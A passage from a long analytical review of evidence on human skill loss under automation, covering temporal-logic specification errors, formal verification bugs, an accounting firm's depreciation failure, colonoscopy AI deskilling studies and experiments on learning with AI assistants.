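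This participant looked for a plan that obeys the rule but defeats its purpose, as the pencil-thin steel rod did with the engineer's specification. If people can learn this habit directly, they may not need to learn it from solutions they understand, which would weaken the argument about lost skill. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to find such cases, and testing people whose jobs already involve finding them, such as lawyers and forensic accountants. But everyone knows how a robot can lose in an invented game, while people who imagine a saboteur in a power grid or a drug trial can only think of him exploiting failures they already know about.

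### Writing a rule is harder than reading one

Linear temporal logic is a simpler relative of the language in the robot experiments. It describes the order of events without clock times, and engineers use it to verify systems and plan robots' movements. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), by Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, examines how well people understand it. They became interested in the question after a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the logic in a talk, and neither he nor an audience with some knowledge of the subject noticed.

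In tests, students and researchers translated between English and formulas, mostly about a panel with red, green and blue lights. When turning formulas into English, students got 23% to 24% wrong and researchers 15%. When turning English into formulas, students got 47% wrong and researchers 28%. People who use check-based safety would mostly have to turn English into formulas, the harder task.

The most common mistake in writing was to leave out "always". Take the requirement that whenever the red light is on, the blue light is on at the next step. The correct formula is

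$$G(\text{red} \Rightarrow X\,\text{blue}),$$

where $G$ means "always" and $X$ means "at the next step". Without the $G$, the formula applies only to the first moment. A system that obeyed the requirement once and then ignored it forever would pass the check.

Another common mistake was misreading "until". In ordinary English, "keep the valve shut until the pressure drops" doesn't imply that the pressure will drop, but in linear temporal logic, "shut until dropped" is false unless the pressure drops at some point. About half of one group of students made this mistake, as did two of the 29 researchers.

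Greenman and colleagues appear to have made a small slip themselves. They describe one common wrong answer, $G(\text{red})\;U\;(\text{not red})$, where $U$ means "until", as impossible to satisfy. But by their own definition, a light that is off at the start satisfies it, because "not red" is already true and $G(\text{red})$ never has to hold. Their description is correct for a light that starts on, which may be what they had in mind. The slip doesn't affect their error rates, but it shows how easily people can overlook a starting condition.

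The 28% error rate exaggerates the problem engineers would have in practice. If it applied to their work and errors were independent, fewer than 4% of specifications with ten formulas would be free of errors. But the researchers had picked questions that had produced many mistakes in an earlier round. Most participants could not test what their formulas meant with the usual software, and some answers counted as wrong were reasonable readings of ambiguous English. An engineer at work would also normally have colleagues to review what she wrote.

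### How much experience helps

People can lose a skill only if those with experience are better at it than those without. The difference between students and researchers suggests that they are, as does older work on Z, a notation for describing software with sets and logic. Psychologists had already shown that people make systematic errors with "if" and "not" in ordinary language. Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot began a series of experiments on whether people make the same errors in formal notation (*Reasoning about formal software specifications*, 1996). Vinter reported the series in his thesis, *Evaluating formal specifications* (1998).

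According to Siu and colleagues' summary of Vinter's results, computer scientists trained in Z did not always reason logically about it. They sometimes treated a case as relevant to a rule because both mentioned the same things, even when the rule didn't apply. If a specification referred to real objects, they tended to rely on everyday reasoning about those objects. Years of experience with formal methods predicted accuracy better than anything else Vinter measured, including the type of training. Short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly.

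This is some of the best evidence that there is a skill to lose, and it suggests that the skill takes a long time to learn. But people who are bad at formal methods may leave the field early, so years of experience may partly measure who stayed. The finding also doesn't show whether the experienced people learnt from understanding solutions, from seeing their own specifications fail, or from using the notation every day.

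Students can do quite well on narrow questions. Siu and colleagues also describe a 2014 study by Andreas Bollin and Dominik Rauner-Reithmayer, who tested students in a course on specification and verification. The students were right 89% of the time about Z symbols and 79% of the time about logical implications, but only 63% of the time about operations that the specification had left incomplete. The last score is probably the most relevant, because noticing what is missing is close to what a person validating a specification has to do.

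More recent results suggest that seniority does not reliably predict how well people write specifications. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues tested researchers at a symposium on a version of the logic for finite sequences of events. Of the formulas these researchers wrote, 34% were wrong. Students taking a course that used this version got 21% wrong one year and 25% the next. Greenman and colleagues warn against comparing the groups directly, because they answered different sets of questions. The symposium researchers also had little time, and fewer than half claimed to know this version of the logic. Even so, the results are consistent with recent practice mattering as well as general expertise, as one would expect if the skill fades with disuse. Beginners on an embedded-systems course, who were tested on the ordinary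 version, got around two-thirds of their formulas wrong.

The kind of feedback people get may also matter. In *Specification Engineering*, a report on a September 2025 seminar edited by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, Alcino Cunha summarizes an experiment with students learning Alloy, another specification language. When a student's specification was wrong, the software could show a counterexample or give some other hint. Only pointing to the exact location of the error helped students immediately, and none of the hints improved what they retained. This is evidence against the idea that people could keep learning just by seeing which specifications fail, though the experiment did not test whether a full explanation of a solution would have taught them more.

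Slow feedback is another obstacle. *Measuring human inferential complexity in formal specifications* points out that developers make most of their key decisions at the specification stage, but often don't learn whether they were right until the project is nearly finished. A machine that returned a design within hours could speed up this learning, but only if somebody examined the design closely enough to see what was wrong with the specification.

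Some of the difficulty comes from the notation and has little to do with expertise. In the same seminar report, Shahar Maoz describes an experiment in which 181 participants read logical formulas of the kind used in specifications. Formulas with fewer negations and operators were easier to understand. He and Ilia Shevrin then wrote a program that simplifies formulas, and it improved comprehension in a second experiment with 57 people. Tools like this could offset part of a decline in skill by making written rules clearer, but they can't supply a condition that a rule's author never thought of.

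### Specifications for real systems

Professional engineers also get specifications wrong, even when they understand the system well. Hurley and colleagues quote Nancy Leveson, a software safety expert at MIT, who holds that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements rather than implementation errors. This is her judgement about accidents, not an error rate, but it suggests that validation was already the weak point before AI systems began to write much of the code.

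Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in three systems that came closer to the check-based ideal. Each system ran across several computers, and its developers had proved important parts of it correct. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) reports 16 bugs, of which three were in the specifications, two in the verification tools, and eleven in the unverified code that connected the proved parts to the rest of the computer. None were in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

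The specialists who developed these systems wrote the code and the proofs themselves and still made mistakes in the specifications, so understanding a solution doesn't guarantee a good specification. But Fonseca and colleagues found the bugs partly by reading the code, which wouldn't be possible if nobody could understand it.

The logic experiments used invented games and coloured lights, so they could not test whether knowing a subject helps people specify what they want. Research on requirements interviews, in which an analyst asks a client what a new system should do, comes closer. In *Effect of Domain Knowledge on Elicitation Effectiveness* (2016), Alejandrina Aranda, Oscar Dieste and Natalia Juristo had postgraduate students conduct such interviews about subjects they knew to different degrees. Knowing the subject gave a small but statistically significant benefit, and general training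 in requirements work also helped. The results also depended a great deal on whom the students interviewed.

Irit Hadar, Pnina Soffer and Keren Kenzi found in *The Role of Domain Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation via Interviews* (2014) that analysts who know a subject can ask more focused questions, but may also assume that they already know the answers. These findings support a modest version of the premise that subject knowledge improves specifications. In an interview, however, the client can supply much of the knowledge the analyst lacks, whereas no client could have told the engineer that a thin tube wrinkles.

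### How far could performance fall?

The surveys of linear temporal logic give a rough idea of how much skill could be lost. If researchers declined to the level of the students, their error rate in writing formulas would rise from 28% to 47%. People who had never studied the logic would presumably do worse. Such a decline would be serious, but even at 28% it is unsafe to rely on one person writing formulas correctly at the first attempt, so review, testing and software tools already have to catch most of the mistakes. The decline would be most dangerous if it also affected the reviewers, because people would then make more mistakes and catch fewer of them.

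Members of the public may have little skill at checking specifications to lose. In the capture-the-flag experiment, they did no better than someone who approved everything. Proposals to let ordinary users approve the rules for their own robots or AI systems would therefore be weak from the start.

None of these experiments measured people's skill before and after a long period of relying on outputs they didn't read, so none tests the argument directly. A direct test would have to involve experts, because they have the most skill to lose. If experts' scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the capture-the-flag experiment, researchers would need about 63 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Testing the same people repeatedly would probably require fewer, but researchers would have to record their scores before they began relying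 on those outputs.

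## What happens to experts who stop practising

Studies of pilots, accountants and doctors whose work was partly automated have had different results, in part because "skill" covers several abilities that fade at different rates.

### What Bainbridge noticed in control rooms

In "Ironies of Automation", Bainbridge observed that engineers automate the parts of a plant they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator watches the automatic system and takes over when it fails. Failures are rare and happen mostly in unusual conditions, so she handles only the hard cases. An operator who runs the plant by hand also handles thousands of easy cases, which teach her how the plant behaves.

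Bainbridge explained how operators get worse at controlling a plant when they only watch it run. An operator in regular practice makes a few well-timed adjustments and the plant settles quickly. After a long period of only watching, she overshoots and has to correct herself, as a beginner would. Her knowledge of what to do in an emergency also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often. She no longer learns which of her ideas work, because she isn't trying any. An operator who has been controlling the plant also knows its state and where it is heading, but one who takes over suddenly has to work this out during the emergency. The more reliable the automatic system is, the less practice its operators get and the more training they may need.

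A checker would similarly leave specification writers with the work it couldn't do. Routine outputs would pass without anyone looking at them. People would have to step in when an output passed but did harm, or when a new kind of problem needed a specification unlike any earlier one.

Unlike plant operators, who stop controlling the plant, specification writers would go on writing specifications, perhaps more than ever. They would only stop seeing how the solutions work. Bainbridge's argument therefore applies to them only if writing specifications and watching outputs pass is not enough practice to maintain their skill.

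### Manual skill and judgement

Bainbridge treated manual skill and knowledge separately, and later research supports the distinction. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had airline pilots fly a simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking involved, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

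The study was small, and nobody had tested the same pilots before they began using automation, so it cannot show how much they had lost. But the pattern fits a broader review, *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), which pooled studies of people who learnt a task and then went without practice. The longer people went without practice, the more skill they lost, and they lost more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones. People in such studies have often learnt the task only recently, though, and experts with decades of practice probably forget more slowly.

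Writing a specification takes almost no manual skill but depends on knowing what should happen, which is where the pilots struggled. A pilot recognising a failed instrument has to notice that a plausible reading can't be right, which is especially close to a reviewer noticing that a plausible formula doesn't mean what its author intended.

### Seven years of correct reports

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm that lost this kind of knowledge. The firm, called AccComp in the paper, has nearly 1,000 employees. Its work for other companies includes tracking fixed assets, such as machines, vehicles and buildings, which lose value over several years.

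This is harder than it sounds, because a company may write off an asset at one rate in its accounts and at another for tax. Suppose a machine costs €100,000, and the accounts write off €10,000 a year while the tax rules allow 25% of the remaining value. After one year, the machine is worth €90,000 in the accounts and €75,000 for tax. The difference grows from €15,000 to about €28,400 after four years, then starts to shrink. An accountant has to track such differences for every asset. If she doesn't, the mismatch can build up for years, and its source becomes hard to find.

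In 2008, AccComp adopted specialised software for this work. The accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method, and the software did the rest. It produced a report laid out like the official tax form, suggested answers to questions from the tax office, and received prompt updates when the law changed. The accountants said it worked impeccably.

Managers replaced the old software in 2015 because they wanted the whole firm to use one system. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to do much of the work in spreadsheets, and they found that they no longer knew how. Some months later, the tax office and clients began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the differences between the two kinds of depreciation, which the old software had always done automatically. One accountant, whom the researchers call Amy,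 said that she and her colleagues hadn't really known "that it is something that should be done". AccComp had to call in consultants from the software's supplier to trace the missing amounts and correct the reports.

This was an error of omission, like the missing condition on the fluid's starting velocity in the draft Navier–Stokes statement. The accountants could not look for a step they didn't know existed. They had chosen the depreciation methods throughout, which is a little like writing a specification, but seven years of making these choices did not preserve their understanding of what followed from them. This is some evidence that people can't stay expert merely by continuing to write specifications, although choosing a method from a known set is much easier than writing a specification from scratch.

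### How reliance fed on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case as a set of feedback loops. People can lighten the burden of the work by doing it attentively, which is slow at first but gets easier as their skill grows, or by leaving it to the software, which helps immediately. Relying on the software makes them complacent, meaning they assume all is well without checking. They then pay less attention to the work and lose skill, so doing it by hand would be an even greater burden, which gives them another reason to rely on the software.

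At AccComp, the accountants' attention weakened in three respects:

- **Activity awareness.** They lost track of what the software was doing. It could display the logic behind its calculations, but they rarely looked.
- **Competence maintenance.** They stopped keeping up with tax law. One colleague attended outside courses and then trained the others, but Amy often tuned out because the software already took care of the rules.
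- **Output assessment.** They sent the software's reports to the tax office without examining them, although they were legally responsible for them. When the tax office asked a question, another accountant, Mary, pasted in the answer that the software suggested.

Output assessment is the part of the accountants' job that most resembles checking a specification. An accountant has to know what a correct tax report would contain to judge one without redoing it, just as a reviewer has to know what a good solution would have to satisfy to validate a specification. Either document may be right in everything it includes and still leave out something important. Output assessment also seems to depend on the other two kinds of attention, because an accountant who doesn't know what the software does, or what the law now requires, has nothing to compare its report with.

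The software's explanations did not prevent the loss, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think they may have encouraged reliance. The accountants knew they could look up an explanation if they needed one, so they felt safe without reading it. AI systems that explain their own solutions may likewise fail to keep people expert if those people have no reason to read the explanations.

Nobody noticed the loss, because every sign that might have revealed it improved. Before the software arrived, the tax office had often queried errors and unclear items. Afterwards these queries almost stopped, and the accountants had more time for other work. Since efficiency had gone up, managers saw no need to make training compulsory or to test anyone's skills. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues model this as a further loop, in which good results make the whole organisation complacent. They add that outside pressure,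 such as the professional standards that hospitals must meet, could counteract this complacency.

The head of the unit, who knew the subject well, was surprised to discover how little the accountants knew. When she asked one of them where some figures in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the software's report.

The accountants recovered their skills by working backwards from old client files, studying the software's manual and the tax rules, and attending training that managers had made compulsory. By mid-2017 they were clearly improving. But they were relearning something other people still knew. The law was written down, and the supplier's consultants understood the calculations. If nobody has ever understood why a machine's solutions work, people may have no one to learn from.

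### How much the accounting case can show

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues conducted 25 interviews with 16 people, but only four of them had lost skills themselves, and nobody had tested their skills before or after. The interviewees reconstructed much of the story from memory. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report on the same firm, says the software was in use for more than a decade rather than seven years. Amy and Mary had joined the department around the time the software arrived and never learnt the finer points of the work, so part of the firm's loss was never-skilling.

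Research on similar software is mixed. The 2018 report cites studies in which auditors who had long used decision aids knew less as a result, but also a study that found no loss of skill among users of company-wide planning systems. It mentions the possible explanation that people lose knowledge mainly when a machine takes over a task and leaves them nothing else to think about. Specification writers would still have plenty to think about, but they might not think about how the solutions work.

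Managers' impressions are weaker evidence. In a June 2026 survey by the consulting firm BCG, executives named problem framing and solution evaluation among the fastest-fading skills. Those skills are close to specification expertise, but the survey collected opinions rather than measuring performance. Managers can overestimate or underestimate a loss of skill, and AccComp's managers failed to notice a real loss for years.

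### Do doctors get worse at finding growths?

Studies of colonoscopy provide the measurements that the accounting case lacks. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, and a higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention. AI systems can help by marking suspected polyps on the screen during the examination.

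In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. As part of a trial, the system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. This let the researchers compare examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had nearly 28 years of experience on average, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

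Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), and most of the doctors did worse individually. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. If exposure to AI caused the whole drop, the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found in about one examination in 17. The number of advanced adenomas they found, the more dangerous kind, barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063 per examination. But these are so rare that a study of this size could easily miss a change.

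### Other explanations for the drop

Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced it. The doctors may simply have been busier or more tired. The true rise was probably larger, because the study left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) classes the result as a "signal" and not a demonstrated effect. A simple before-and-after comparison cannot rule out trends over time, seasonal variation or a change in the patients.

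Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. The odds of finding an adenoma fell by 27% in the raw counts and by 31% after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for such differences, so age and sex don't explain the fall. However, the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, and the chance of finding a growth depends heavily on that reason.

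The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* gives the detection rate with AI as 25.3% (186 of 734). This is lower than the doctors' rate before AI was introduced, which is puzzling because AI raises the rate by about 8 percentage points on average in randomised trials. Perhaps the doctors had got worse and the AI made up only part of the loss, or perhaps the patients examined that winter had fewer adenomas to find. The differences between the 25.3% and the two rates without AI are small enough to be due to chance, so these figures can't show which explanation is right.

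Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost a skill. They were still practising, since they performed 648 of the 1,382 later examinations without AI. People with decades of experience are also unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. More plausibly, they searched differently. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who rely on AI to spot polyps may put more effort into other parts of the job, such as checking that they have seen the whole surface of the bowel. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite research showing that doctors' eyes move less across the image when AI is on. They take this to mean that doctors wait for the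 AI to mark something instead of searching systematically.

Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question. They also pointed out that if doctors who use AI on some days search less carefully on the others, the examinations without AI will look worse than they should, and a trial comparing the two will exaggerate the AI's benefit.

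### A second study found no clear loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often a doctor found at least one polyp that she judged to be 5 mm or larger. Norway's national register uses this measure because it needs no laboratory analysis, but it depends on the doctor's estimate of size. Six of the doctors were experienced, with more than 1,000 colonoscopies each before the study, and their results are the ones to compare with Poland's.

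| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 |
| Finding counted | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Before AI | 28.4% (226/795) | 28.3% (304/1,075) |
| With AI | 25.3% (186/734) | 26.7% (291/1,088) |
| Later, without AI | 22.4% (145/648), with AI still in use on other days | 27.2% (284/1,045), after the AI's removal |
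| Odds ratio, later against before (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89), adjusted for patient differences | 0.93 (0.76–1.12), not adjusted for them |

Three of the experienced Norwegian doctors did worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced, and three did better. Overall, the interval runs from a drop of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2. The study is evidence against a loss as large as the 6 points in Poland, but it can't exclude a smaller one. The Polish drop may have been as small as 1.6 points, so the two results conflict less than they first appear to.

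Pedersen and colleagues seem to have overestimated the study's power. They planned 688 examinations per phase for each experience group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35%. The usual formula requires about 1,370 per phase, so 688 is enough only if the two groups are combined. For one group alone, the chance would be about 50%. The experienced doctors performed over 1,000 examinations in each phase, more than planned. The seven less experienced doctors performed only 476 in the last phase, and three of them performed 25 or fewer. This group found more polyps while the AI was on, but showed no clear gain or loss after it was removed.

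The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If AI makes doctors less watchful, and they become watchful again after they stop using it, both results could be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves.

Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the AI. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that such doctors may be reluctant to use it effectively. If so, they kept doing the work themselves and had little reason to lose the skill, and we can learn little from the study about doctors who do come to depend on AI.

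A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that doctors' detection rates without AI did not fall after AI was introduced, and that the doctors with the highest rates improved faster. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result reassuring. But as Pedersen and colleagues note, doctors can improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

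People who wrote specifications for AI systems would be closer to the position of AccComp's accountants than to that of doctors looking for polyps. A doctor who uses AI still sees the bowel for herself in every examination, and adenomas look the same as they did before she started using it. AccComp's accountants no longer saw how the software arrived at its figures, and tax law kept changing while they weren't paying attention. Machines would likewise keep producing new kinds of solution, and each year that people didn't study these solutions would leave more to catch up on.

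## What newcomers fail to learn when a machine supplies the answers

Some of AccComp's accountants had never fully learnt the work that its software did. Over several decades, never learning a skill (never-skilling) may matter more than losing one (deskilling), because every expert eventually retires. If careers last 40 years and a profession stays the same size, half of its members will have trained under a new way of working 20 years after it begins, and all of them after 40. Experts who have only become rusty can refresh their knowledge and teach others, but nobody can do this once they have all been replaced by people who never had the skill.

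Never-skilling is also harder to detect than deskilling. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes deskilling as the most visible kind of failure, because a person's results fall below their earlier ones. A newcomer has no earlier results to compare against. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) argues that the gap in skill may stay hidden until a novel problem requires judgement that nobody in the organisation has had to develop. For people who rely on checked outputs, such a problem might be one that needs an unfamiliar kind of specification.

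Some people will never learn a skill because nobody hires them to practise it. According to payroll data cited in *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), the number of employed software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022, while the number of older developers at the same firms has grown by 6% to 12%. AI may be only one of the causes, but it is good at the small features and bug fixes that graduates have traditionally started with. Most of the senior developers who now review designs started with the same kind of work.

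### Why effort and errors teach

People tend to remember what they have had to produce better than what they have only read, although rereading can give better results at first. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read a short passage, then either read it again or write down what they remembered. Five minutes later, those who had reread it recalled slightly more, 81% against 75%. A week later, they recalled 42%, against 56% for those who had practised recalling it.

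Manu Kapur found a similar benefit for mathematical ideas in *Productive Failure in Learning Math* (2014). Some students tried to invent a measure of how consistently a footballer scored before their teacher explained standard deviation. Others heard the explanation first. Both groups learnt to do the calculation, but the first group understood the idea better and applied it better to new problems. Like people writing a specification, these students had to turn a loose idea into an exact definition. A student who proposes the gap between a player's best and worst years, for example, may notice that it ignores all the years in between.

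John Sweller and Graham Cooper showed in 1985, however, that beginners in algebra could learn more efficiently by studying worked solutions than by solving every problem themselves. Later research found that this advantage shrinks, and can reverse, as learners gain skill. These results count against a strong claim in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026), that people do not learn to prove theorems by reading completed proofs, since beginners evidently learn something from reading. Richardson and colleagues also argue that people learn from failed attempts which problems are worth investigating. If so, people would acquire part of their skill at writing specifications this way, but the argument is theoretical and they did not test it.

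### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

Much of the discussion of never-skilling concerns doctors, but Monnerat points out in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* that direct causal evidence from clinical trainees is still lacking. The most relevant experiment so far is in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, where Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that lets a program do several things at once and that none of them had used before. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete, correct code for both tasks. The participants had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

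The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. With only 26 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 27 percentage points. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four people in the other group did not.

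The groups differed most on questions about finding faults in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI had met more faults of their own. The median was three errors without AI and one with it. One common error was forgetting to write "await" before a call to Trio's pause function. Without "await", the call only creates an object describing the pause, and the program carries on without waiting. The programmer then gets a warning that something was never awaited. To get rid of it, she has to learn how Trio runs functions, which was one of the quiz topics.

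Scores within the AI group varied a great deal with how people used the assistant:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
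| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The participants who repeatedly sent their code back to the AI to fix or check came closest to relying on a checker, and they learnt least. Those who asked questions to improve their own understanding did about as well as people without AI. But these groups were tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so better programmers may simply have asked better questions. Participants who typed out the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it, so copying out a solution is apparently not enough to learn from it.

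The Next Web's *Never-skilling* describes the participants as mostly junior engineers, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. They were new to Trio rather than to programming, and the more experienced ones also scored lower on average with AI than without it. Even an experienced specification writer would likewise be a newcomer to each new kind of solution.

Participants had little reason to learn, because they received a flat $150 and were told to finish as fast as possible. People whose jobs depended on Trio might have been more attentive. But many employers also reward speed, and people find it hard to abstain from AI. In two pilot studies, 35% and about 25% of those told to work without it used it anyway. Participants were also quizzed on existing code and did not have to say what a new program should do, so the quiz was closer to checking a solution than to specifying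 one.

### Practice scores that did not last until the exam

A larger experiment, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), tested whether nearly 1,000 high-school students did better in a mathematics exam after practising with AI. According to *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026), about 50 classes at a large school in Turkey had four 90-minute sessions. In each, a teacher explained a topic, the students practised on set problems, and then they sat an exam on similar problems without any help. During practice, some students had only their books and notes, some had an assistant much like ordinary ChatGPT, and some had an AI tutor that gave hints instead of answers.

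Students with the unrestricted assistant scored 48% higher in practice than those who used only books and notes, but 17% lower in the exam. Those with the guided tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam. A manager who saw only the practice scores would have wrongly concluded that both tools helped students learn more. AccComp's managers made a similar mistake when the tax office stopped asking questions.

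The students also misjudged their own learning. Dolan reports that those with the unrestricted assistant thought they had learnt as much as the others, and that those with the tutor thought they had done significantly better. If newcomers to specification writing made the same mistake, they would see no reason to seek extra practice.

The comparison between the two tools is flawed because they differed in accuracy as well as in how they helped. The unrestricted assistant was right only 51% of the time, while the researchers had given the tutor the correct solutions. Some of the harm may have come from students learning wrong methods. *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* (Medical Brief, 2026) describes a review that calls this being "mis-skilled". A machine whose outputs have all passed a sound check would do less of this harm, so the exam result alone does not show what happens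 when learners receive only correct answers.

### Correct answers can do harm too

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) removed this problem, at least for mathematics, by giving the AI the right answers in advance. They recruited 1,222 adults online for three experiments. In the first two, people worked through fraction problems such as $(7/8 - 1/2)\times 5/6$. Some had the AI in a sidebar and could get the solution just by typing "answer?". The AI then disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The third experiment used reading-comprehension questions. Participants could skip any question, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

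| Final three questions, without AI | People analysed | Solved: earlier AI / no AI | Skipped: earlier AI / no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people in the AI group could pass by copying its answers. They excluded 6 of 191 people from the AI group and 43 of 163 from the other, so more weak solvers remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened everyone with a test before giving anyone the AI. The difference in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

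In that second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who used it for hints or clarification and 77% for the group without AI. Asking for answers may not have caused the lower score, because people who use an AI differently may also differ in other ways. The few who had the AI but reported not using it solved 89%. They had worked unaided, as had the group without AI, so the AI cannot explain the difference between the two. Unless it was chance, people who ignore an AI are better at fractions or more motivated, and those who ask for answers may be worse or less motivated. The groups had similar scores on the three easy problems at the start, but such a short test could miss these differences.

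Most of these adults already knew how to do fractions, so the experiments measured the effects of missing some practice and perhaps losing the will to try, not whether anyone failed to acquire a skill. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. Persistence matters for checking specifications, since people in the capture-the-flag experiments often seem to have stopped looking too soon.

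All three papers tested people within minutes or hours of using AI. Roediger and Karpicke's results suggest that a later test might show a larger loss, since the benefit of effort appeared only after a delay. But if people did worse only because they had become used to having help, the loss might disappear by the next morning.

### What the longer studies measured

The evidence on learning over months is weaker. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites a ten-week study by Jošt and colleagues in which 32 undergraduates learned React, a tool for building web pages. Those who relied more on AI acquired less skill. But struggling students may have turned to AI more often, which could produce the same pattern.

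Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German campus three times over six months. Their summary says that people were less confident in their ability to verify answers where they performed worst, and that accuracy fell from 95% to 48%. Accuracy fell across four increasingly difficult problems, from a simple percentage to an optimisation problem, not over the six months. Harder problems would produce such a fall whether or not anyone used AI.

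The three rounds had 21, 36 and 23 participants, and some people dropped out while others joined, so changes between rounds may reflect who took part. The researchers had no comparison group and ran no statistical tests. They asked people who had used ChatGPT on a problem whether they thought its solution was correct and whether they could prove it, but did not test whether they could verify an answer. On the hardest problem, the share who believed the answer was correct exceeded the share of correct answers by about 35 percentage points. This suggests overconfidence, although the two figures may describe partly different people. The study provides little evidence about whether using AI weakened anyone's ability to check answers.

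### Workers who kept what they had learnt

Some people do learn from AI and keep what they learn. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company. An AI system suggested replies during chats, and agents could send, edit or ignore them. Agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour with the system, and less experienced agents gained most. During outages, agents who had used the system for some time still handled chats faster than they had before they got it.

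This is better evidence about real work than an hour-long experiment, and it is evidence against a simple rule that machine answers prevent learning. But the suggestions were short, and an agent could read one, see why it might work, and find out from the customer whether it did. The suggestions also drew on conversations by the company's best agents, so new agents may have been learning from experienced colleagues through the machine.

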